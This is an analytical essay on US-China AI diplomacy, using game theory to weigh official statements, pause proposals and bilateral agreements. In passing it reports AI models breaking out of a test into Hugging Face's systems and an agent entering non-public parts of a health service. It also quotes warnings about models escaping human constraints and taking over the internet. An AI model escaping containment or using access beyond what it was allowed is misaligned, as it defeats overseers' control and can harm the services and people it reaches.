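China's main governance texts all say AI should be safe. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025 under the internet regulator's guidance, lists preventing loss of control among its principles. Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. In July he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control," in the translation that MIRI uses. After Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control." The Party-owned newspaper Global Times (2026) carried the report.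 Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations," but Xi mentions no regulations in Xinhua's report.

Every government, even one that means to win, wants its AI to stay under human control, because a system its makers can't control is no use to them. A ruling party that worries about its hold on society has an additional reason. A People's Daily commentary on 1 December described safety and controllability as an increasingly important precondition for high-quality AI development. On that view, safety helps China develop AI faster or better, and the government doesn't have to choose between safety and capability.

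Chinese officials have also consistently called for shared governance. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in July 2025, called for international cooperation on safety, standards, infrastructure and open-source AI, and Chinese diplomats have made a similar case at the United Nations. This kind of shared governance would mostly spread capability. In November 2026, Qing Yuan's article on the challenges of global AI governance, published in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, cited World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models and receive 91% of the industry's venture capital. *Qiushi*'s own extract of the article lists remedies that include computing power and training for developing countries. The extract also criticizes countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export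 controls. China would have good reason to ask for all of this even if it wanted the lead, since looser export controls would help it catch up.

None of these texts contains an offer to give up capability if others do. Among senior officials, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closest in January 2025, when he told the World Economic Forum that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, "we will see a 'gray rhino'," meaning an obvious and severe threat that everyone ignores. He said China was ready to discuss robust rules under the United Nations. Ding was favoring some form of joint restraint over a mutual race (P), which is weak evidence against deadlock. He didn't say what the rules would forbid, or what China would do if its rivals stopped first.

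A July 2026 commentary by Zhong Yan on *Qiushi*'s website comes closer to ruling such an offer out. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong treated loss of control as a real danger and quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that it will happen. But Zhong wrote that the answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop and use AI, and that countries should speed up governance while they develop it. This position rejects giving up AI altogether, which hardly anyone had proposed, but leaves open whether China would join a narrower halt to the training of frontier models.

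When the two governments agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said they needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A China Daily editorial in November called for putting cooperation first and keeping competition within limits. Chinese officials and state media thus accept that some competition will continue, much as Bessent did when he said military safeguards had nothing to do with the race.

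### A warning about human survival

Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* article, published three days before the Shenzhen meeting, used stronger language than any of these statements. It said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that in an "intelligence explosion," or runaway improvement in AI, systems might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, an American expert on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

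The article matters because how a government ranks joint restraint against a unilateral lead depends partly on how much danger its leaders perceive. *Qiushi* is written mainly for Party officials, so the warning is harder to dismiss as meant only to lull Americans, though given the timing, that may have been part of its purpose. As jacquesthibs notes, some may read the article as the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

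Qing Yuan's proposals are much milder than the diagnosis. Qing Yuan wanted governments to set red lines that nobody may cross and keep AI under human control, but also to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Because rival blocs were unlikely to agree on everything soon, Qing Yuan proposed that countries start with "low-sensitivity" projects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and build trust from there. By the standard of Yoder and Haynes's model, these steps are too small to reveal much about a government's intentions, because even one that wants the lead would be willing to cooperate on flood forecasting.

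### Liu Chong's proposal

One Chinese writer, Liu Chong, did raise the possibility of stopping. He directs a centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, which Chen Yixin runs. At the end of September 2026, Liu proposed that Washington and Beijing build a common language for AI risk. The two presidents had just agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and the next round of talks was due in November.

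Choi Heon-gyu describes Liu's proposal in a report for the South Korean agency Newspim, citing the South China Morning Post. Liu wanted the two sides to agree on how much autonomous behaviour by an AI system is dangerous, which kinds of model behaviour count as security incidents, and when rising risk means that developers should slow or halt training. Unlike Qing Yuan, who asked for red lines, he thought the technology was changing too fast for fixed ones and preferred a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. Neither country would have to share core technology or model parameters, or adopt the other's industrial policy. The arrangement was meant to survive even if the technological competition worsened.

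Liu's question about training is more relevant to joint restraint than anything in the official texts, because a halt to training would limit capability directly. But a government could agree on when a halt would be justified without promising to halt. If it wanted the lead, it could help write the definitions and later deny that its own models met them. Liu also asked American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because so many of their best models are closed. Such disclosure would be a bigger concession for the United States than for China, whose leading companies already publish many of their models' weights.

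Still, if both governments had agreed in advance on which behaviours call for a halt, and a Chinese model showed one of them, Beijing would have to halt or visibly break its word. A government that planned to race regardless might therefore prefer vague terms. If the Chinese government adopted the proposal and let others check the tests, that would be modest evidence that it would accept restraint.

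It is unclear how much Liu's article shows about the state's position. Liu can't order companies to stop training, and as a CICIR researcher he may be floating an idea for officials, trying to persuade them, or giving his own opinion. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese policy doesn't all come from Xi, and that what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas" helps inspire and shape it. Because CICIR is so close to the security services, the article probably means that discussing a halt to training is acceptable in those circles. But the *Qiushi* article that followed in November didn't call for slowing down, and Xi didn't mention training in Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting. The minister in charge of CICIR had also described AI as an arena of rivalry, and where he and Liu conflict, the minister's words should count for more.

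Other Chinese scholars have proposed more modest steps. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wants to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities." In *Beyond the AI Race*, she recommends exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and channels for reporting incidents, because she thinks a sweeping bargain is unrealistic while the two countries trust each other so little. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences went much further in an interview with a commentator at the People's Daily, arguing for putting safety first. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran excerpts under the words "Better slow than sorry," with a notice that the views weren't necessarily the paper's. Because state newspapers printed his argument, we can infer that the Party tolerates it, but not that the Party agrees with it.

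### Whether Beijing is racing for AGI

Much of this would look different if Chinese leaders aren't trying very hard to build AGI. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that they care more about resilient supply chains and getting AI used throughout the economy. Chinese companies do work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. But they have limited computing power, are progressing more slowly, and think recursive self-improvement is still a long way from taking off. Policymakers seem to agree. In Chan's account, the government worries most about political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and unrest that might threaten the Party.

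The emphasis on application in Xi's 2025 remarks and in the five-year plan supports Chan. But in April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing "通用人工智能," the standard Chinese term for AGI, although it can also mean the kind of general-purpose AI that already exists. Company leaders are less ambiguous. According to the Chinese version of Xiao's September article, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu have both spoken publicly about AGI. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. The government does not necessarily share these companies' aims.

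On balance, the evidence suggests that the leadership mainly wants wide industrial use of AI and that AGI is a secondary aim, though a secondary aim in China can still get a great deal of money. Americans may also have overestimated China's progress. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, and that observers often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. The 2030 goal is one such ambition.

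If Beijing places little value on being first to AGI, it could prefer joint restraint even if it saw no danger. But the value of restraint depends on what a halt would forbid. A government that values winning at 3 and a catastrophe at −10 would always prefer a halt worth 4. If the halt also slowed the industrial use of AI, and was therefore worth only 2, the same government would race unless the risk of catastrophe was above about 8%.

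If Chinese leaders prefer restraint because they think AGI is far off, that preference could also disappear quickly. That belief gives them little reason to want a lead, but also little reason to make concessions for an agreement. Chan asks why they would accept a slowdown if they don't think a crisis is imminent. If they came to believe AGI was near, they would see both more danger and a larger prize, and they might shift towards preferring a lead just as a halt became urgent.

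### The side that is behind

Sceptics have a simpler explanation for Chinese calls for global rules. China is behind, so it gains from almost any limit on the leader, whatever it would do with a lead of its own. Suppose China has the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, with 3 for joint restraint, 3.5 for leading a mutual race and 0.5 for trailing in one. If China gives itself a 20% chance of coming out ahead, the race is worth

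$$0.2 \times 3.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1.1.$$

Joint restraint is worth nearly three times as much, so China would be sincere in asking for a treaty, but it would also cheat if it could get away with it. On this reading, Chinese support for limits shows that China prefers joint restraint (R) to losing the race, as practically any trailing government would. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives another reason to be cautious. In the 2024 talks, the Foreign Ministry's North America department led for China rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance, and Beijing seemed to treat the dialogue largely as a way to steady relations with Washington. Officials with that purpose would talk about AI safety even if they cared little about it.

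Some limits would not help the country that is behind, contrary to what the sceptics assume. A ceiling on how capable models may become would help China if American companies had already reached it, because Chinese companies could catch up. But an immediate halt would keep China in second place for as long as it lasted. If China values permanent second place at 1 and the race at 1.1, it would rather race, so for this halt it is in deadlock.

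Chinese commentators make this argument. The experts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), a Global Times article, see American proposals to slow down as a way to contain China and preserve the American lead. The Chinese government has rejected calls for a slowdown on similar grounds. A government that expected to gain from any limit on the leader would have welcomed those calls. China may also be close enough to the lead to prefer racing. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks. In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, the laggard is harder to persuade to pause than the leader.

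Beijing may also have made no offer because it fears inspection. Huang Jingyang, a scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, expects no strongly binding agreement because compliance is hard to verify and inspections would touch on technological sovereignty. He thinks the two countries might manage to report incidents and malicious use to each other and let their scientists meet. Even if China preferred joint restraint, it could refuse a verified halt because it fears inspection, as Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control would predict.

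Even so, it is odd that Beijing hasn't offered to stop training more capable models if the United States does the same. Beijing would risk little by making the offer while Trump was sure to refuse, and the offer would embarrass Washington in front of the countries whose support China wants. Stalin's government made a similar proposal about the atomic bomb in 1946. Beijing's failure to do the same suggests its leaders don't want a halt on present terms, don't think the danger is close enough to bother, or worry that the United States might accept. An offer to freeze frontier training while the United States is still ahead would be much better evidence of a preference for joint restraint than another call for human control, because China would be giving up its chance to catch up.

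## How the two governments answered calls to pause or prohibit frontier AI

Neither Beijing nor Washington has publicly offered to stop training more capable models if the other does. But researchers, campaigners and AI companies have asked governments to pause or prohibit frontier AI, and officials have answered some of them. An answer can show whether a government's preferences fit a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma only if that government thought it was being offered joint restraint (R).

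Four written proposals differed in how far they depended on the other country:

| Proposal | What it asked for | Of whom | Did it depend on the other country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, with governments to impose a moratorium if they didn't act | Not explicitly, though the pause was to cover all key actors |
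| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Nobody in particular | It didn't say |
| "Pacing the Frontier," July 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI development, but no slowdown yet | The US government | The effort was to be international |
| Essay by Anthropic's chief executive, September 2026 | Slower improvement of AI models | Companies and democratic governments, and China as far as possible | Partly, and the US was to keep its lead |

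### A pause in 2023 and a prohibition in 2025

The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 letter about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, when no Chinese company had a model as good. Limiting models to GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI at once and left Chinese companies free to catch up. The US government could have rejected the limit for that reason alone, even if it would have welcomed a halt that treated both countries alike.

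In early April, reporters asked President Biden whether AI was dangerous, and he said it could be but it remained to be seen. His administration collected voluntary safety promises from leading companies in July and issued its executive order in October. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April and final ones in July, which covered services offered to the public and exempted systems that developers kept to themselves. Neither government stopped companies from training larger models, though that doesn't necessarily mean either had rejected the calls for a pause or prohibition.

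A government could also have refused a pause in 2023 for reasons that had little to do with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) now wants AI companies to slow down, but thinks a pause "made little sense back then." He argues that 2023 models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. A government that agreed with him could have rejected a pause in 2023 and wanted one in 2026 without changing how much it wanted to lead.

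The 2025 statement was even less specific. It named no government, proposed no means of verification and did not explain what one country should do if another continued development. A government could read it as requiring it to stop alone or as calling for a worldwide ban. Neither the United States nor China has adopted a prohibition since, but this is again poor evidence of what either would do if the other adopted one.

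### What Vance was comparing

In a May 2025 interview, New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vance compared a pause that China ignores (S) with a continued race (P). His answer, like the British memorandum on the Seistan railway, leaves out the case in which both sides hold back, so it doesn't show which game he thinks the United States is in.

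The vice president's uncertainty is still slightly encouraging, because he could have said no if he were set on winning. But the word "enslaved" implies a very low value for S, the US payoff if it pauses and China does not. If S is −18 and the other stag hunt payoffs stay the same, the United States should pause only if it is more than 95% sure that China will too.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, not the unilateral pause Vance described. It quotes PauseAI, which it describes as the most extreme of these organisations, as asking mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China must also sign. Vance's worry about being the only one to stop is a reason to demand good verification in such a treaty, but not to refuse one that China is visibly keeping.

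### Tools to slow down later

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools," and wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (full text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

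Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, which is wrong, or at least unproven, because companies in a stag hunt would feel the same pressure. Many of their employees asked for a way to slow down together, which is some evidence that those employees, at least, would prefer a joint slowdown to racing.

The letter was an unusually undemanding test for Washington, because supporting the tools wouldn't commit the government to using them. A government that thought it might one day want joint restraint would have good reason to accept, and so would one that planned to cheat, since the same tools would let it look into Chinese data centres. Accepting would therefore reveal little, but refusing would suggest that the government didn't expect ever to want a joint slowdown.

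The administration's position that September was that companies could handle the matter themselves. The cryptocurrency news site CoinGape reports in *President Trump Says US Will Not Stifle AI Growth as Industry Expands* that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said companies could slow down whenever they thought their models were unsafe. They sometimes do, and OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer. But the signatories complained that competition keeps companies from slowing down for long unless their rivals do too. In the remarks CoinGape reports, Kratsios doesn't address that complaint or mention China.

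The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended a more specific response to the letter, in which Washington would use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. If the administration did this, it would show some interest in joint restraint without yet agreeing to any.

### Trump's answer to Amodei

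Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published his essay on 12 September. He worried that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet. He proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible." He did not want to halt training, but hoped that slowing down would allow an extra year or two for safety research.

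Trump answered within a day, saying the warnings were exaggerated and blaming "negative forces" for predicting things that wouldn't happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT." The same day he called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

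Like Vance's, the warning that China could eclipse the United States during a slowdown holds only if China slows down less. Trump had used similar reasoning in May, when he cancelled a signing ceremony because he disliked a draft order on AI. He said he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The draft concerned American companies, so his objection shows how he felt about unilateral restraint.

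Trump's claim is also hard to reconcile with his boast that the United States is leading by a lot, because a country that far ahead could slow down for a while without being overtaken. For this reason, the newsletter writer Alberto thinks in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the West could follow Amodei's plan without losing its lead. Either Trump thinks the lead is more fragile than he admits, or fear of China isn't his main reason for refusing.

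His remarks at the end of September bear more directly on how he ranks joint restraint (R) against a unilateral lead (T). On 26 September, when he also cited America's lead as a reason not to work with China, he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes." Three days later he promised to "never stifle" AI. In neither remark did he make an exception for the case in which China stops too. Taken literally, "never" means that he would continue even if China held back, which would imply that he prefers a unilateral lead to joint restraint.

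But he made the promise on a day of events with technology executives, where he had good reason to sound firm, and nobody had offered him Chinese restraint in return. He said "never" about slowing down alone and may not have considered a joint slowdown with China.

Mint's *Trump's AI game plan* quotes Trump's prediction on 29 September that there would be "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place. In the earlier example from RAND's model, the shared harm from racing had to exceed 2 for the game to be a stag hunt, but it has to exceed 2.5 if second place is worth nothing. Trump also calls the danger a hoax, which puts the harm near zero. A president who held both beliefs would want the lead even if he were certain that China would keep its word.

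*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes significant safety legislation or global cooperation as unlikely before a major incident. An incident could change Trump's estimate of the danger, but it would have to be frightening enough to outweigh a prize he thinks only one country can win.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day he promised never to stifle AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

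In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the Accord advocates steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. He also applauds the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China. The administration thus accepted measures close to some of his, but Trump continued to reject the slowdown they were meant to support.

Checking whether a company follows its own safety rules need not slow its model training. China isn't a party to the Accord either, so the choice is between a race with auditors and a race without them. A president who wanted to win could easily prefer the auditors, because they might catch a fault that would otherwise embarrass an American company or set it back.

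### Whether Beijing rejected restraint or the terms

Amodei proposed a slowdown on terms that were poor for China. He wrote that pacing would give developers more time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI," and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. According to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted better protection against the theft and unauthorised copying of American models.

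Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The Korea Times also quotes an editorial in the state-run Global Times that calls the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. In a passage that Alberto quotes, the editorial accuses Amodei of wanting to preserve American hegemony and exclude China from AI governance.

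Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article the day after Amodei's essay, though he probably wrote it earlier. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that he wanted to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. Like Guo, he favoured governance, but neither is quoted as saying whether China would slow down on equal terms.

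A government with either ranking would have rejected Amodei's terms. In the earlier example, a race in which China has a 20% chance of coming out ahead is worth 1.1 to it. Suppose that stricter chip controls cut the chance to 5%, and that leading is still worth 3.5 and trailing 0.5. The slower race would then be worth

$$0.05 \times 3.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.65.$$

China would refuse this proposal unless it valued the added safety at more than 0.45. But it would welcome an even-handed halt, which it values at 3 in a prisoner's dilemma and 4 in a stag hunt. Guo's answer therefore shows that Beijing disliked this proposal, but not whether it would exploit an American halt or join it.

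Guo offered cooperation in general terms but made no counter-offer, such as a promise to slow down too if Washington dropped the chip controls. This is mild evidence that China does not strongly want joint restraint, but a foreign ministry may also see no reason to bargain with the head of a company. Two weeks later Liu Chong, at the think tank CICIR, raised the question of when to halt training, so Beijing's answer to Amodei had not ended discussion of the subject.

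### A verified joint pause

The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each lab to be able to verify that the others had stopped. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded from this that both the United States and China would have to take part. The Council's article calls such a pause an extremely complex form of arms control and warns that there may not be time for it.

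However, Anthropic was setting out conditions, and a company can't make either country's laboratories stop. Amodei doesn't want a pause now anyway. In his November essay, he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against a pause that authoritarian states also observe. He still wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety and to keep the export controls.

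Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman took their warnings to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The United States and China, both permanent members, could each have used the occasion to propose a limit on both countries. But executives can only brief the Council, and member states decide what to put to a vote, so the briefing didn't require either government to accept or refuse anything.

As far as is publicly known, neither government has offered the other a verified joint pause in frontier training, and no one else could make that offer on their behalf. Of these official answers, only Trump's "never" shows a clear preference between joint restraint and a unilateral lead, and it favours the lead. It would be much stronger evidence if he had said it in reply to a Chinese offer to stop.

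## What the bilateral agreements on AI committed each side to

The United States and China have never agreed to stop training more capable models, but they reached several smaller agreements about AI between May 2024 and November 2026. An agreement would be good evidence that a government prefers joint restraint (R) to a unilateral lead (T) if that government gave up a capability it wanted. The public record does not clearly show that either government did, though two of the promises concern military uses that one side's armed forces might have wanted to keep as options.

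None of the agreements is a treaty. Each government gave its own account of what the two had agreed, and the accounts differ:

| Agreement | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | The two sides exchanged views on AI risk, and the US raised China's misuse of AI | The two sides exchanged views on AI risk, and China objected to American restrictions |
| Nuclear pledge, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
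| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | No major military operation without a person involved | AI must always remain under human control |

### One day in Geneva

When they met in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold the Geneva talks. Officials met on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. They promised only to keep talking, so neither side had anything to breach. No second round had taken place when Biden left office eight months later.

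Attending took a day of officials' time, and either government would have attended whether it wanted restraint or a lead. Their failure to meet again is slightly more informative, because another meeting would have taken so little time. Neither government seems to have cared enough about the subject to set aside other disputes, such as the one over chips.

### Was the nuclear pledge free?

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Both governments published the sentence. It rules out letting software decide to launch, but leaves both countries free to use AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets and recommend a response. A president with only a few minutes to act on a computer's warning might have little real control over the decision.

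The United States had already adopted this policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made similar commitments. China had made no equivalent promise, but it had said since 1964 that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and it kept launch authority with the Party's top leadership.

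Washington needed at least six months, and probably a year, to get Beijing to agree to a one-sentence commitment. Before the California meeting, the South China Morning Post reported that the two presidents were about to make a pledge about AI and nuclear weapons, but they didn't. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match the American commitment. In July China suspended its arms-control talks with the United States because of weapons sales to Taiwan.

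Those who think the pledge was free point out that hardly any government would want automated launch. Let g be the yearly benefit of automation, such as a better chance of retaliating after a surprise attack. Let e be the chance in a year that the system launches by mistake, and L the harm if it does. A government should keep people in charge when

$$eL > g.$$

If a mistaken launch would be 10,000 times as bad as automation is useful, a government should refuse to automate unless the yearly chance of a mistake is below one in 10,000. That threshold doesn't depend on what the rival does. A government facing a higher chance would hold back even if its rival automated, as Nixon did with germ weapons, so it is in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. Chinese leaders also have a political reason to hold back, because the Party has always insisted on commanding the army and software that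 could launch missiles would weaken that command.

One argument that China really changed its position is that g may differ between the two countries. In 2024 China had roughly 600 nuclear warheads, against about 3,700 in the American stockpile. A smaller force is easier to destroy in a first strike, so automatic retaliation is worth more to the country that has one. The Pentagon also thinks China is building the means to launch its missiles before incoming ones land, which would leave its leaders very little time to decide. Faster American weapons would therefore raise g for China, so a rival's choices can matter after all. And if the promise required China to give up nothing, it is hard to see why Beijing withheld it for so long.

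China's most likely loss was diplomatic. It has long argued that the United States should renounce first use of nuclear weapons and cut its much larger arsenal before asking China to accept limits, and agreeing to American wording weakened that position slightly. There is no public evidence that China was planning automated launch. The delay therefore suggests that Beijing changed what it was willing to say to Washington about nuclear weapons, but not what it was willing to build. Even if China gave up an option it valued, the pledge would show little about restraint in frontier AI training, where the possible gains from going ahead alone are far larger.

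A breach would be hard to detect because neither country lets the other inspect its launch software. A government that automated retaliation to deter an attack would want its enemies to know, since a secret system deters nobody, but one that automated to save time would have good reason to hide it.

Agence France-Presse reported in May 2026 that hardly any further cooperation had followed the pledge, and blamed China's determination to narrow the American lead (*China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, The Standard).

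### A dialogue under two names

That month Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new AI dialogue. According to The Standard, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would work out a "protocol," particularly to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Two governments can share that goal while racing each other as hard as they can, as in Root's model, where cooperation supports nonproliferation.

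In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If a rival takes an offer to talk as a sign of weakness, even a government that sincerely wants restraint has a reason not to make one.

The two sides met at the New York headquarters of JPMorgan Chase on 20 September, four days before Xi's White House talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (2026). The proposal is evidence that Washington wanted to avoid an accidental crisis, which it would want whether or not it also sought a lead in AI.

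*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' texts. Both say the dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and include a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026," and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026." Neither text forbids any model, experiment or weapon.

The two governments also use different names for the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence." Beijing kept "AI" in its own text, and its Foreign Ministry said only that China "respects the US side's wording," according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The episode matters more than the name because the White House had announced an agreement that China wouldn't quite confirm.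 Something similar happened two months later on a more important subject.

### What an alert would cost

The incident channel is a greater commitment than the dialogue because a government that used it would have to admit that something had gone wrong. But the two governments haven't said publicly what counts as an incident, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* as soon as the White House published its text. In mid-November, EconoTimes found in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that they still hadn't said who would staff the channel, what they would report or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent was still saying that the two countries were setting up the channel.

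The choice of threshold would greatly affect which incidents require an alert. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into parts of an Australian health statistics service that weren't open to the public. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. By that standard, Washington would have had to send an alert if the service had been Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, Washington could probably have stayed silent, because OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records. Under Bessent's description, the need for an alert would depend on what each government regards as a threat to national security.

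Until the two governments agree on a threshold for reporting incidents, neither can accuse the other of breaking the agreement by keeping quiet. Each government would also need to know about the incidents, and Triolo notes that it would first have to make its own AI companies report serious ones. A government that passed such a law and then told its rival about a failure nobody else had discovered would give up some secrecy and pride, which would be better evidence of its intentions than the agreement to set up the channel.

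Even so, it would be evidence about avoiding accidents, and a government would want to avoid an unintended war whether it sought a lead or restraint. The usual comparison is with the Cold War. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It was useful in later crises, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for another two decades.

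The dialogue could eventually produce something more demanding. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing tests has a downside for each country, because they reveal which abilities it worries about and perhaps what its own models can do. Shared tests would also be useful in a later agreement to halt training, because both governments would need to recognise a dangerous model. But EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the dialogue didn't mention testing, and exchanging methods wouldn't oblige anyone to withhold a model that failed.

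### A person in major military decisions

The understanding of November 2026 could have been the most costly of the four. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne gives three versions of it from the same interview:

- People should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes."
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions."
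- Neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved."

The first would affect almost every modern armed force, because some ships' defences can already fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. The third would require very little. A general could meet it by approving an operation on Monday and letting drones choose their own targets until Friday, because a person would have been involved in the launch. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, also raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each attack or only the operation as a whole.

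China's account is even vaguer, because its call for human control doesn't mention military operations. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding.

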